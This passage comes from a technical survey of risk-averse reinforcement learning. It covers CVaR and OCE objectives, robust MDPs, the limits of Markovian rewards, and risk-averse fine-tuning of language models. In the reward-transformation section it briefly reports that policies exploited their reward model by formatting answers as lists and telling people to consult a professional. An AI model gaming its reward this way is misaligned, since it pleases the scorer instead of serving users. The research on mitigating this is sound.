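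An iterated risk measure can also be less cautious than a static one. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent either to a state with a 25% chance of losing 10 and otherwise no loss, or to a state with a certain loss of 6. At α = 0.5, the two states have CVaRs of −5 and −6. The worst half of the coin's results is the second state, so the iterated value is −6. But the worst half of all outcomes consists of a 1/8 chance of losing 10 and a 3/8 chance of losing 6, which gives a static CVaR of −7. The iterated value is milder because the loss of 10 is averaged into the first state's −5 before the two states are compared.

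For the entropic measure, the two objectives coincide. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

E[ exp(−(r₁ + r₂)/λ) ] = E[ exp(−r₁/λ) · E[ exp(−r₂/λ) | s₂ ] ],

and the inner expectation is exp(−V/λ), where V is the entropic value of the second step. The past contributes only a common factor, which can't change the ranking of actions. Discounting complicates this slightly. The entropic value of γX at temperature λ is γ times the value of X at temperature λ/γ, so an agent that maximises the entropic risk of a discounted return becomes less cautious at later steps.

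For other measures, the user has to choose whether to use a static objective, which considers only the risk of the whole episode. Mortensen and Talebi (2026) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that such an objective may let an agent pass through high-risk states as long as the overall risk stays under control. That is acceptable for an investor who cares about final wealth, but may not be for a robot that works near people.

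### Plans that look wrong halfway

Wang and colleagues built a test problem with two states. In the first, every action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second, a safe action gives 0.5, while a risky one gives 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The objective is static CVaR at α = 0.25.

Always choosing the safe action gives a total of 0.5 or 1.5, so the CVaR is 0.5. Always choosing the risky action gives a total of 0 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/8 and more than 1 otherwise, so the CVaR is also 0.5. Tossing a fair coin between the two actions lowers the CVaR to 0.375. The best policy chooses the risky action only after a first reward of 0. Its total is 0 with probability 1/8 and 1.5 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0.75.

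Now suppose that the first reward was 0 and the agent recalculates. From the second state onwards, the risky action has a CVaR of 0, because its 25% chance of a reward of 0 makes up the entire worst quarter of outcomes. The safe action has a CVaR of 0.5, so the agent would abandon the plan and choose the safe action. An agent that always recalculated would choose the safe action after either first reward and get an overall CVaR of 0.5 instead of 0.75.

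This is what researchers mean when they call static risk time-inconsistent. Both calculations are correct, but the probability of ending with nothing changes between them. At the start it is 1/8, which fills only half of the worst quarter of outcomes. After a first reward of 0 it is 1/4, which fills all of it. The agent has to commit to the better plan in advance to benefit from it.

The problem affects many risk-averse versions of distributional reinforcement learning, a popular practical method that estimates the whole distribution of future rewards. At each step, these versions choose the action whose distribution has the best risk value. Wang and colleagues note that this rule isn't consistent with any Bellman equation and can diverge. In their test problem, it would always choose the safe action.

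### Adding a budget to the state

The best policy in the test problem has to remember the first reward, but it doesn't need a full record of the past. It only needs to track how far the total reward is from b, the number in the definition of an OCE, which stays fixed for the whole episode. For CVaR, b is the threshold below which shortfalls count, and its best value here is 1.5. After a first reward of 0, the agent is 1.5 short of the threshold, and the risky action is better because it leaves an average shortfall of 0.375, compared with 1 for the safe action. After a first reward of 1, the agent is 0.5 short, and the safe action is better because it leaves no shortfall, while the risky action leaves an average of 0.125.

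Bäuerle and Ott used this idea for CVaR in 2011, and Wang and colleagues extend it to every OCE. Their reduction works as follows.

1. Add a number b, the budget, to the state.
2. After each reward r, replace b with b − r.
3. Pay nothing until the last step, and then pay u(r − b), where r is the last reward and b is the budget just before it.
4. Find the policy with the highest average payment for each starting budget, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
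5. Choose the starting budget b₁ that maximises b₁ plus that average payment.

The proof is short. Write R for the return. By the update rule, the final payment equals u(R − b₁). The best achievable OCE is

max over π of max over b of { b + E_π[u(R − b)] } = max over b of { b + max over π of E_π[u(R − b)] }.

The equality is exact because the order of two maximisations makes no difference. The inner problem on the right is only to maximise the average payoff, and standard theory guarantees that some optimal policy for it depends only on the current state and budget. When this policy starts from the best budget, b*, its OCE is a maximum over all b, so it is at least the value at b*, which is the best achievable OCE. The policy is therefore optimal.

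The reduction adds little to what the agent must learn, because the rule for updating the budget is known. Computation is harder, since the budget is a continuous number and the objective used to choose the starting budget can have several local maxima. Wang and colleagues handle both problems by rounding rewards to a fine grid.

They measure the cost of learning by regret, the total gap between the best OCE and the OCE of the policies used over K episodes. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, regret is at most the regret of the ordinary learning algorithm multiplied by the largest absolute value of u on [−1, 1], plus small error terms. With an algorithm called UCB-VI, for S states, A actions and H steps, the bound is

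(max |u|) · √(S·A·H·K), up to logarithmic factors.

For CVaR, the first factor is 1/α, so at α = 0.05 the bound is 20 times as large as for the mean. Average regret per episode falls as 1/√K over K episodes, so the same guarantee takes 400 times as many episodes. A sharper analysis in the same paper gives a CVaR bound that matches the known lower bound, so the 1/α factor comes from using a general method and can be improved. For the entropic measure, the first factor is λ(exp(1/λ) − 1), which is 1.7 at λ = 1 and about 2,200 at λ = 0.1.

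Wang and colleagues also give a version based on policy gradients, which adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its payment. They tested both versions on the two-state problem, with ten runs each:

| Objective | UCB-VI version | Gradient version | Best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Mean − variance | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
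| Mean − 2 × variance | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Entropic, λ = 1 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Entropic, λ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Memory helps with every objective except the entropic one, as the theory predicts. With neural networks, training for CVaR first settled near 0.5, the value without memory, at about 2,000 steps and reached 0.75 only at about 8,000, so a run stopped early would have missed the gain. The experiment confirms the theory, but the problem is too small to give much evidence about performance on large tasks.

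### An error in a popular decomposition

Another approach to static CVaR adds a risk level to the state instead of a budget. It starts from the worst-case form of CVaR, whose adversary can do the reweighting in stages. The adversary first reweights the next states by factors ξ(s′) of at most 1/α, and then continues from each next state with the risk level α·ξ(s′):

CVaR_α(R) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{α·ξ(s′)}(R | s′).

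The formula is correct for a fixed policy that depends only on the state and step. In 2015, Chow and colleagues turned it into a method for finding the best policy, and many papers built on theirs. The method was practical because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a budget can take any value, and because one calculation seemed to give the best policy for every α at once.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the method can fail no matter how finely one divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent makes its only decision, which is whether to gamble or abstain. Gambling gives a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and abstaining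 gives 0. The objective is CVaR at α = 0.5.

If the agent abstains, the worst half of outcomes is state 1, and the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% chance of −50 and a 30% chance of 10, and the CVaR is −14. Abstaining is therefore optimal, with a value of 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error comes from the order of the choices. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy and then the adversary responds, but the decomposition lets the agent choose its action in state 1 after seeing how much weight the adversary has put there. If the adversary puts all its weight on state 1, the agent gambles for an average of 40. If it puts a weight of only 0.4 there, the agent abstains and the total is 6. The adversary's best compromise is a weight of 0.6, which gives 4. The risk level in state 1 is then also 0.6, and both actions there have a CVaR of 0. The method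 therefore gives the same value to the right action and to one whose true CVaR is −14.

In general, max-min is at most min-max, and the two can differ. The budget method avoids this problem because it only swaps the order of two maximisations, and Hau and colleagues confirm that their result does not invalidate it. They also prove that a risk-level decomposition does work for the quantile, whose formula has a maximum where CVaR's has a minimum.

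Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that the value the method reports for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR. Any error is therefore overconfident, which is the wrong direction for a safety method. They also showed that a single policy cannot be optimal for every risk level. In a variant of the counterexample with three actions, the best plans for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a remaining risk level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. No rule that depends only on the state and the risk level can give the best action for all three. Their proof covers deterministic policies, and they recommend training a separate policy for each α of interest.

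### Policy gradients that discard data

Large problems usually need policy gradients instead of exact calculation. The standard version for CVaR runs the current policy N times, keeps the αN runs with the lowest returns and adjusts the policy to improve those. At α = 0.05, only 50 of every 1,000 runs contribute to learning.

Discarding all but the worst runs can also stop learning altogether. For example, a policy might fail on 30% of runs, with a return of 0, and succeed on the rest, with a return of 1. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of a batch usually contains only failures. Their returns are all the same, so the gradient is zero, and the successes don't affect the update. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success". Learning can resume only if a batch happens to contain so few failures that the worst fifth includes a success. The paper proves that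 the probability of this falls exponentially as the gap between α and the fraction of runs with the same low return grows.

*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every run but cuts off returns above a threshold. The formula for CVaR shows why this makes sense. Since max(b − X, 0) = b − min(X, b), it can be written as

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − ( b − E[min(X, b)] )/α }.

For a fixed b, raising this quantity means raising the average return capped at b, and every run helps to estimate that average. If b is set to the current policy's α-quantile, which is 0 in the example, successes and failures again count the same. Setting b to 1, the α-quantile of a policy that fails on fewer than 20% of runs, rewards each success.

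*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) instead adds a second term that raises the α-quantile of the return and can use data from all runs. In experiments on tasks where risk-averse behaviour can be verified, this greatly improved sample efficiency and sometimes produced a good cautious policy where other methods failed.

### How much data caution needs

Better algorithms can't remove the whole cost, since rare events are rare in any sample. Mortensen and Talebi study iterated OCEs with a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. They ask how many draws an algorithm needs to come within ε of the best value, with discount factor γ. For CVaR, and leaving out logarithmic factors, their upper and lower bounds are

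S·A / (ε² (1 − γ)⁶ α²) and S·A / (ε² (1 − γ)² α²).

The upper and lower bounds both scale as 1/α², so halving α quadruples the number of draws needed in the worst case. The bounds differ in how they scale with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and an earlier method designed for CVaR already achieves the fourth power of the horizon rather than the sixth. For the entropic measure, the number of draws grows exponentially in the horizon divided by λ.

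They also prove that some measures can't be learned from any finite number of draws. This is true if u is minus infinity anywhere, unless the OCE is simply the mean. The clearest example is the measure that values a lottery at its worst possible outcome. Under this measure, an action that always leads to a good state and one that fails once in a billion tries have very different values, but almost any sample will look the same for both. The argument also applies to static OCEs.

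Often there is no simulator, only a fixed set of past records, as in medicine. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, treat this case for both static and iterated OCEs. Their algorithms subtract a penalty from the estimated value of each action, and the penalty is larger where the data contain fewer examples. With K recorded episodes, the loss compared with the best policy is at most of order

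L · H² · √(C·S/K).

Here L is the steepest slope of u over the relevant range, which is 1/α for CVaR and exp(H/λ) for the entropic measure. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often that pair appears in the records. The paper's lower bound also falls as 1/√K, so no algorithm can improve on that rate. Coverage may be the harder requirement in practice, because careful people create few records of the dangerous situations that matter most for training a cautious policy.

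An OCE can also appear in a constraint. Constrained reinforcement learning normally limits an average cost, which permits disasters if they are rare enough. Replacing the average with an OCE makes the limit apply to bad outcomes too. Under suitable conditions, the problem still reduces to a weighted sum of reward and constraints, which standard algorithms can optimise while adjusting the weights. Several policies can share the best possible CVaR because CVaR ignores good outcomes, so Rigter uses a constraint to pick the one with the highest average return among them.

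### When the model of the environment is wrong

So far the transition probabilities, though perhaps unknown to the learner, have been the same in training and in use. A robust Markov decision process drops this assumption and judges a policy by its average return under the worst plausible transitions. Its Bellman equation, which He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, credit to Iyengar (2005), is

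V_h(s) = max over a of { r_h(s, a) + min over P in U_h(s, a) of E_P[ V_{h+1}(s′) ] },

where U_h(s, a) is the ambiguity set for action a in state s at step h.

This equation requires rectangularity, meaning the adversary can choose the transitions for each state and action independently of the others, but real errors are often linked. Suppose a delivery drone flies out and back along a valley in a steady wind of unknown direction, and each leg takes 10 minutes with the wind and 20 against it. The round trip takes 30 minutes whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set includes a headwind on both legs, so the robust plan allows 40 minutes.

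Rigter describes several ways to reduce this conservatism. One limits how many transitions can take unfavourable values. Another uses a finite list of complete candidate models, which keeps the links between errors but rules out the Bellman equation, making the calculation much harder. Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, keep rectangularity but place a Wasserstein ball around the transition models estimated from past episodes. They show that the average value over the estimated models, minus a constant times the ball's radius, is a lower bound on the robust value. One can then plan with ordinary methods and subtract a penalty that shrinks as data accumulate.

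A KL penalty gives the simplest robust Bellman equation. Let P° be the transition probabilities in training, and let the adversary pay λ for each unit of KL divergence from P° at each step. By the identity proved for the entropic measure, the minimum has a closed form:

min over P of { E_P[V_{h+1}(s′)] + λ KL(P‖P°) } = −λ log E_{P°}[ exp(−V_{h+1}(s′)/λ) ].

The right-hand side is the entropic value of the next state, so the robust equation is the Bellman equation for iterated entropic risk. Without discounting, iterated entropic risk equals static entropic risk. An agent that allows for errors in every transition therefore chooses the same policy as one that assumes the model is correct but is averse to variable returns, if both use the same λ.

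Other ambiguity sets correspond to other iterated measures. If the adversary can multiply each transition probability by at most 1/α, the robust value is iterated CVaR. In *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) prove that robust and risk-sensitive objectives are equivalent, whether the adversary is restricted by penalties or hard limits. Their definition of iterated risk differs slightly from the classical one. They also show that policy gradients reach the best policy under their definition in small problems where the gradient is known exactly. The classical definition doesn't guarantee this. The equivalence shows that rectangularity and the compounding of iterated risk both come from giving the adversary a fresh allowance at every step, as in the ten lotteries.

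Robust policies are also harder to learn by trial and error, since the agent practises only in the training environment. A state that is rare there may be common after deployment. He et al. measure this mismatch by the largest ratio of how often the agent visits a state under the worst-case transitions to how often it visits that state in training. They prove that any algorithm's regret must grow with this ratio and that, if the ratio is unbounded, learning can take exponentially many episodes.

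### Appended tokens and tool calls

When a language model writes a single response, its state is the text so far and its action is the next token. The next state is the old text with that token added, so the transition is deterministic and known. Neither a KL ball nor a limit on density ratios can add outcomes that the original distribution rules out, so the robust Bellman equation reduces to the ordinary one, whatever the radius. Randomness within a response comes only from the model's own sampling, whose probabilities the developer can compute exactly. Static risk measures still apply, because sampled responses can earn different rewards.

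That changes when the model searches the web, runs code or waits for a user to reply. The next state then includes text the model didn't write, and the distribution of that text may differ between training and use. Suppose a search tool fails on 1% of calls in training and on 5% after deployment. A KL radius of about 0.042 at each call is enough to include the deployed tool. If the tool never failed in training, no KL radius is enough. The developer then has to add failures to the training environment, or use a Wasserstein ball and decide how far an error message is from a page of results.

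Even a 1% failure rate in training gives the model too little practice with repeated failures. Three failures in a row occur once in a million sets of three calls in training, but once in 8,000 after deployment, where the failure rate is 5%. That is 125 times as often, and each further consecutive failure multiplies the ratio by five. The exponential difficulty that He and colleagues describe could therefore matter most in long tasks with many tool calls.

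## Can risk aversion be written into the reward function?

The methods in the previous section change the objective, the state or the training algorithm. A designer who wants a cautious agent might hope to change only the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a certain $900,000 with a 50% chance of $2,000,000. The gamble has the higher mean, but most people would take the certain sum. Economists explain this choice with a concave utility function, which makes the second million worth less than the first. If f is such a function and G is the return, a cautious agent maximises E[f(G)]. The designer needs a new reward function that leads an ordinary agent, which maximises expected return, to make the same choices as the cautious one.

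Standard algorithms assume a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Writing risk aversion into such a reward almost always fails when the problem has more than one step.

### Each step or the total

The obvious attempt is to apply f to the reward at each step. Suppose f is the square root and an episode has two steps. Plan A gives a reward of 9 and then 0. Plan B gives a reward of 4 at each step with probability 0.8, and 0 at each step with probability 0.2.

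| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 9 | 6.4 |
| Mean square root of the total | 3 | 2.26 |
| Mean sum of the two square roots | 3 | 3.2 |

Applying a concave function to each step's reward makes the agent favour rewards that are spread evenly over time. With the square root, for example, rewards of 4 and 4 count for more than 9 and 0, so the agent can prefer a plan whose total reward never exceeds 8 to one that guarantees 9. Penalising uncertainty about the total requires applying the concave function to the total instead.

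No choice of step rewards solves the problem. Suppose there are two steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1. The square root of the total is then 0, 1 or 1.41, so a second reward of 1 should add 1 if the first reward was 0, but only 0.41 if it was 1. A Markovian reward has to add the same amount in both cases. The argument works for any strictly concave f and any discount factor γ, because f(1 + γ) − f(1) is less than f(γ) − f(0).

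### The theorem of Skalse and Abate

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result. Take two Markovian reward functions on the same states and actions, with the same discount factor γ ≥ 0.5, and let G₁ and G₂ be their returns. Suppose that, for every pair of infinite sequences of state–action pairs ξ and ξ′,

G₁(ξ) ≤ G₁(ξ′) if and only if G₂(ξ) ≤ G₂(ξ′).

Then there are constants k > 0 and m such that G₁(ξ) = k·G₂(ξ) + m for every ξ.

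Two Markovian rewards that rank all certain outcomes the same way can differ only in scale and an added constant. Neither difference affects choices between gambles, so the two rewards also rank all gambles the same way. A risk-averse version of a reward would have to keep the ranking of certain outcomes but change the ranking of gambles, so it can't be a Markovian reward.

The proof turns each sequence into a list of discounted counts, one for each state–action pair. A pair's count is the sum of γᵗ over every step t at which it occurs. The return is a linear function of these counts, and the counts always sum to 1/(1 − γ). Each sequence is therefore a point in a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, with one corner for each pair. Sequences that contain only two of the pairs lie on the edge between those corners. When γ ≥ 0.5, they fill the whole edge, much as binary digits can represent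 every number between 0 and 1. The flat surface through the centre of the simplex on which G₁ is constant meets the edges at enough points to determine the surface. Each of these points corresponds to a sequence, and since these sequences have equal G₁, they must also have equal G₂. G₂ is therefore constant on the same surface, so it is a multiple of G₁ plus a constant.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition γ ≥ 0.5 is necessary, but some lower limit on γ is. At γ = 0.1, later rewards can't outweigh a difference in an earlier one, so a reward function with values 0, 1 and 2 ranks all sequences the same way when the 2 is replaced by 3, even though the new return isn't a scaled and shifted version of the old one. This has little practical importance because most applications use a γ of at least 0.9.

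The theorem rules out the standard risk-averse utilities. Unless the original reward is trivial, no Markovian reward has a return equal to any of these:

- exponential: −exp(−cG₁), for any c ≠ 0;
- isoelastic: G₁^(1−c), for c > 0 and c ≠ 1, or ln G₁;
- quadratic: G₁ − cG₁², for c > 0 and returns up to 1/(2c).

These results depend on Skalse and Abate's definition of expressing a task, which requires the reward function to rank all policies correctly. If the desired policy only had to be optimal, a designer could express any policy that always takes the same action in a given state by giving that action a reward of 0 and any other action −1. But the designer would already need to know the policy, and the best cautious policy often depends on past rewards, not just the current state. The ranking of imperfect policies also matters because training rarely reaches the optimum.

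A designer can still attach a large penalty to a particular event, such as a crash, but choosing the size of the penalty is difficult. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of published reward functions for autonomous driving. Even under the most risk-averse of these functions, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 do.

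### The reward hypothesis

The theorem bears on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the wider claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and prove that a Markovian reward can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

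The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two distributions.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it remains better when both are mixed in the same proportion with any C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

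Together they guarantee a utility u for each history, such that the agent prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is new. It requires that putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Utility then has the form

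u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

A utility equal to the square root of total reward violates the fifth axiom, because adding the same reward to the start of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor that depends on the histories. When the added reward is 1, the factor is 0.41 for histories with totals of 0 and 1, and 0.77 for totals of 1 and 2.

Exponential utility satisfies this condition when rewards are non-negative and the original return G is undiscounted. With u = 1 − exp(−G/λ), a step with reward r gets the new reward 1 − exp(−r/λ) and the discount factor exp(−r/λ). At λ = 1, two rewards of 1 give 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.86, which equals 1 − exp(−2). This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because they fix the discount factor, while Bowling and colleagues let it vary with the transition. The method relies on the product form of exponential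 utility from the previous section. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) notes that non-negative rewards become multipliers between 0 and 1 in this form. So a designer who can change both the reward and the discount can express entropic risk without adding memory.

CVaR violates a more basic axiom, independence. Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example with α = 0.5. A certain 0 has a CVaR of 0, and a fair coin toss between −1 and 2 has a CVaR of −1, so the certain 0 is better. Now suppose that the agent receives its chosen option only half the time, and otherwise receives 2. The CVaR is still 0 with the certain option but rises to 0.5 with the coin toss, so the coin toss is now better. Maximizing expected utility cannot produce this reversal, even if the utility depends on the whole history.

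Bowling and colleagues also discuss an agent that maximises the mean of its total reward minus a multiple of the variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1. If the variance penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A policy that can't see the first reward can't do this. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and note that a richer state overcomes it. However, the mean-variance objective also violates independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, but an equal mixture of the two is worth 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0. A reward defined on the richer state can therefore make the best policy optimal but may still rank other policies incorrectly.

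A goal can violate the axioms and still be reasonable. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a notation whose meaning comes from the preferences it expresses. It describes the assumptions that Bowling and colleagues use to connect reward to preferences as one choice among many. Someone who cares about the worst fifth of outcomes may reasonably reject the independence axiom, but no reward function expresses that concern exactly.

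### Memory or a different objective

If the goal is to maximize an expected utility, a reward that depends on the history can express it. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a new transition as the increase it causes in the utility of the whole history. In the example with rewards of 0 or 1, the new reward for a success is 1 after a failure and 0.41 after another success, as required. The drawback is that the reward may depend on everything that has happened.

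Adding a running total to the state is often enough to write risk aversion into the reward function. Ávila Pires and colleagues call this total the stock. It plays the same role as the budget in the previous section, with the sign reversed. Without discounting, the reward for moving from a stock of c to a stock of c′ is f(c′) − f(c). Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving f(final stock) − f(initial stock). This reward is Markovian in the enlarged state, so ordinary algorithms apply. With discounting, f must also keep its shape when its argument is multiplied by γ. The shortfall function min(x, 0) does, but exponential utility doesn't.

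Ávila Pires and colleagues also prove that no reward can reproduce an objective that isn't an expected utility, even with the stock in the state. Optimising CVaR therefore requires choosing the initial stock in a separate optimisation, which corresponds to choosing b in the OCE.

The remaining option is to change the objective and the algorithm that optimises it. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways to specify a goal, including the expectation of a function of the return and reward machines, which give the reward function a finite memory. They argue that none of the 17 is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise with current techniques.

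Exponential utility with discounting shows the difficulty. According to *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), dynamic programming can optimise it only if the level of caution changes over time, as the previous section described. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) looks for the best policy that stays the same over time, and notes that earlier work, mostly based on policy gradients, had no guarantee of finding it.

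### One score for a whole response

Text generation avoids the theorem's main restriction. When each action adds a token to the text so far, as in *From r to Q* (2024), two different texts never lead to the same state, so the possible texts form a tree. In a tree, the state determines the whole path, so a reward at the end can be any function of the original return. Skalse and Abate mention this exception but give it little weight because a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, which the designer does have for text.

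Most language model training treats the whole response as one action, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. Replacing the response's score r with u(r − b), for any fixed b, therefore makes the objective exactly an expected utility. Without a constraint on the policy, this doesn't change which response is best, because the response with the highest score also has the highest utility. It matters when a KL penalty keeps the policy from always choosing that response, because the best policy then weights each response by exp(u(r − b)/β) instead of exp(r/β).

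An OCE requires more, because the best b depends on the policy's distribution of scores. Suppose a policy's scores follow the earlier lottery (10 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1). Its CVaR at α = 0.2 is −5, and its best b is 10. A second policy always scores 4, so its CVaR is 4. If the designer keeps b at 10, each point below 10 subtracts 5, and the second policy is valued at 10 − 5 × 6 = −20. Training would then favour the riskier policy. At b = 4, the second policy gets its correct value of 4 and the first gets −8.

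Entropic risk is again the exception, because changing b only multiplies exp(−r/λ) by a constant. Any fixed b therefore gives the same ranking of policies for a prompt. The constant still matters in training because it changes how strongly the reward counts relative to the KL penalty, and how strongly it counts on one prompt relative to another.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

An influential fixed transformation came from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They wanted a policy that samples from the reference policy's responses, conditional on the response being good, where "good" means that a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. By Bayes' rule, this policy multiplies each reference probability by P(good). The usual objective multiplies it by exp(u/β) instead. At β = 1 the two agree if u = log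 P(good), which under the Bradley–Terry model is

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of the reference response. For other values of β, the policy uses P(good) to the power 1/β.

This utility is concave. It rises almost one for one with the score well below the reference point and is nearly flat well above it. A reward model probably can't reliably tell apart two responses with a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. With β = 1, training on the raw score nevertheless multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10, while training on the transformed score multiplies them by 1.01.

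The transformation also changes how several scores combine. Suppose one response beats its references for helpfulness and harmlessness with probability 0.9 each, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have equal sums. If the two judgements are independent, the sum of the transformed scores is the log probability that a response is good in both respects. The balanced response therefore scores higher, since that probability is about 1.8 times as large for it as for the other.

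Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on a small PaLM 2 model. For helpfulness, they set r_ref for each prompt at the estimated 85th percentile of scores from the model before reinforcement learning. For harmlessness, they based it on the scores of variations of "I can't answer that". At every distance from the starting policy, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the untransformed one, as judged by two models not used for the training reward. Very high and very low scores both became rarer. So did two tricks that exploited the reward model: formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

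The reference point was essential. Using the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 gave worse results than the raw reward. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores, so a score of 0 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, because subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change the best policy.

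Doubling this utility and adding a constant would make it meet the conditions for an OCE. The best b would then be the score that the policy's responses beat half the time on average, so it would rise as the policy improved. With a fixed reference, by contrast, the incentive to improve fades once most responses exceed it.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether risk aversion explains the benefit. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict returns. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model after one pass through the data.

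| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid of centred score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of centred score | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid did far better than the raw score, but its win rate still fell during training. The plain sigmoid, which Fu and colleagues propose, did best even though it is concave only above the reference point. When a score falls from 3 below the reference to 6 below, the log-sigmoid drops by 2.95 and the sigmoid by 0.045, so the sigmoid gives little extra weight to the worst responses. Minimum–maximum scaling did nearly as well with no curvature. At any given moment it only shifts and shrinks the scores, which is equivalent to a stronger KL penalty. Raising that penalty directly also improved the win rate.

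Limiting the incentive for high scores therefore seems to matter more here than caution about low ones. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to its effect on the critic, which learns poorly from very large rewards. Consistent with this, the benefit was smaller under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no critic.

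## What happens when a language model is trained on the best or worst of its own results?

A transformation such as the log-sigmoid changes each response's reward independently of the others. CVaR depends on how responses rank against each other, so training for it requires a batch of responses from the current model. Developers can give extra weight to the worst results to make rare harmful output less likely, or to the best results to help the model find solutions it seldom produces. Both uses depend on the scores being correct.

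### The worst episodes in a batch

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to optimize CVaR. In each iteration, the language model writes one continuation for each of 128 prompts. A fixed reward model scores the continuations, and PPO updates the language model on only the lowest-scoring ones, with the usual KL penalty.

Keeping only the worst episodes from the start risks the problem described earlier, where the worst fifth of a batch are all failures and the policy learns nothing from them. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start from a model that has already learned to imitate positive or non-toxic text, and they phase the selection in. The first 30 iterations use all 128 episodes. The number then falls steadily until 95% of the way through training, after which the policy trains on only the worst fraction α.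 On one task, with α = 0.4 and 194 iterations, the number doesn't reach its minimum of 52 until roughly the last ten iterations. Over the whole run the policy uses about 73% of the episodes, so training is much less cautious than α = 0.4 suggests.

In each task, the model continues the beginning of a text. For film reviews from IMDB, a classifier rewards continuations with positive sentiment. For comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages (the Jigsaw dataset) and for web text (RealToxicityPrompts), another classifier rewards non-toxic ones. Most experiments used GPT-2 (117 million parameters), and only film-review experiments used GPT-J (6 billion). The table compares ordinary training with CVaR training. "Hard prompts" are those whose own text scores worst.

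| Task and model | Score on hard prompts | Score on all prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 → −0.44 | – | 44.3 → 47.4 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 → −1.11 | 1.01 → 1.24 | 22.1 → 23.0 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 → 2.06 | – | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.44 → 2.83 | 4.29 → 4.58 | 147 → 155 |

CVaR training did better on hard prompts in every comparison. The result for Wikipedia comments is the most reliable, because the difference is large compared with the variation between three training runs. The result for GPT-2 on film reviews is less reliable, because the difference is 0.72 and the standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.51. The other two rows come from single runs.

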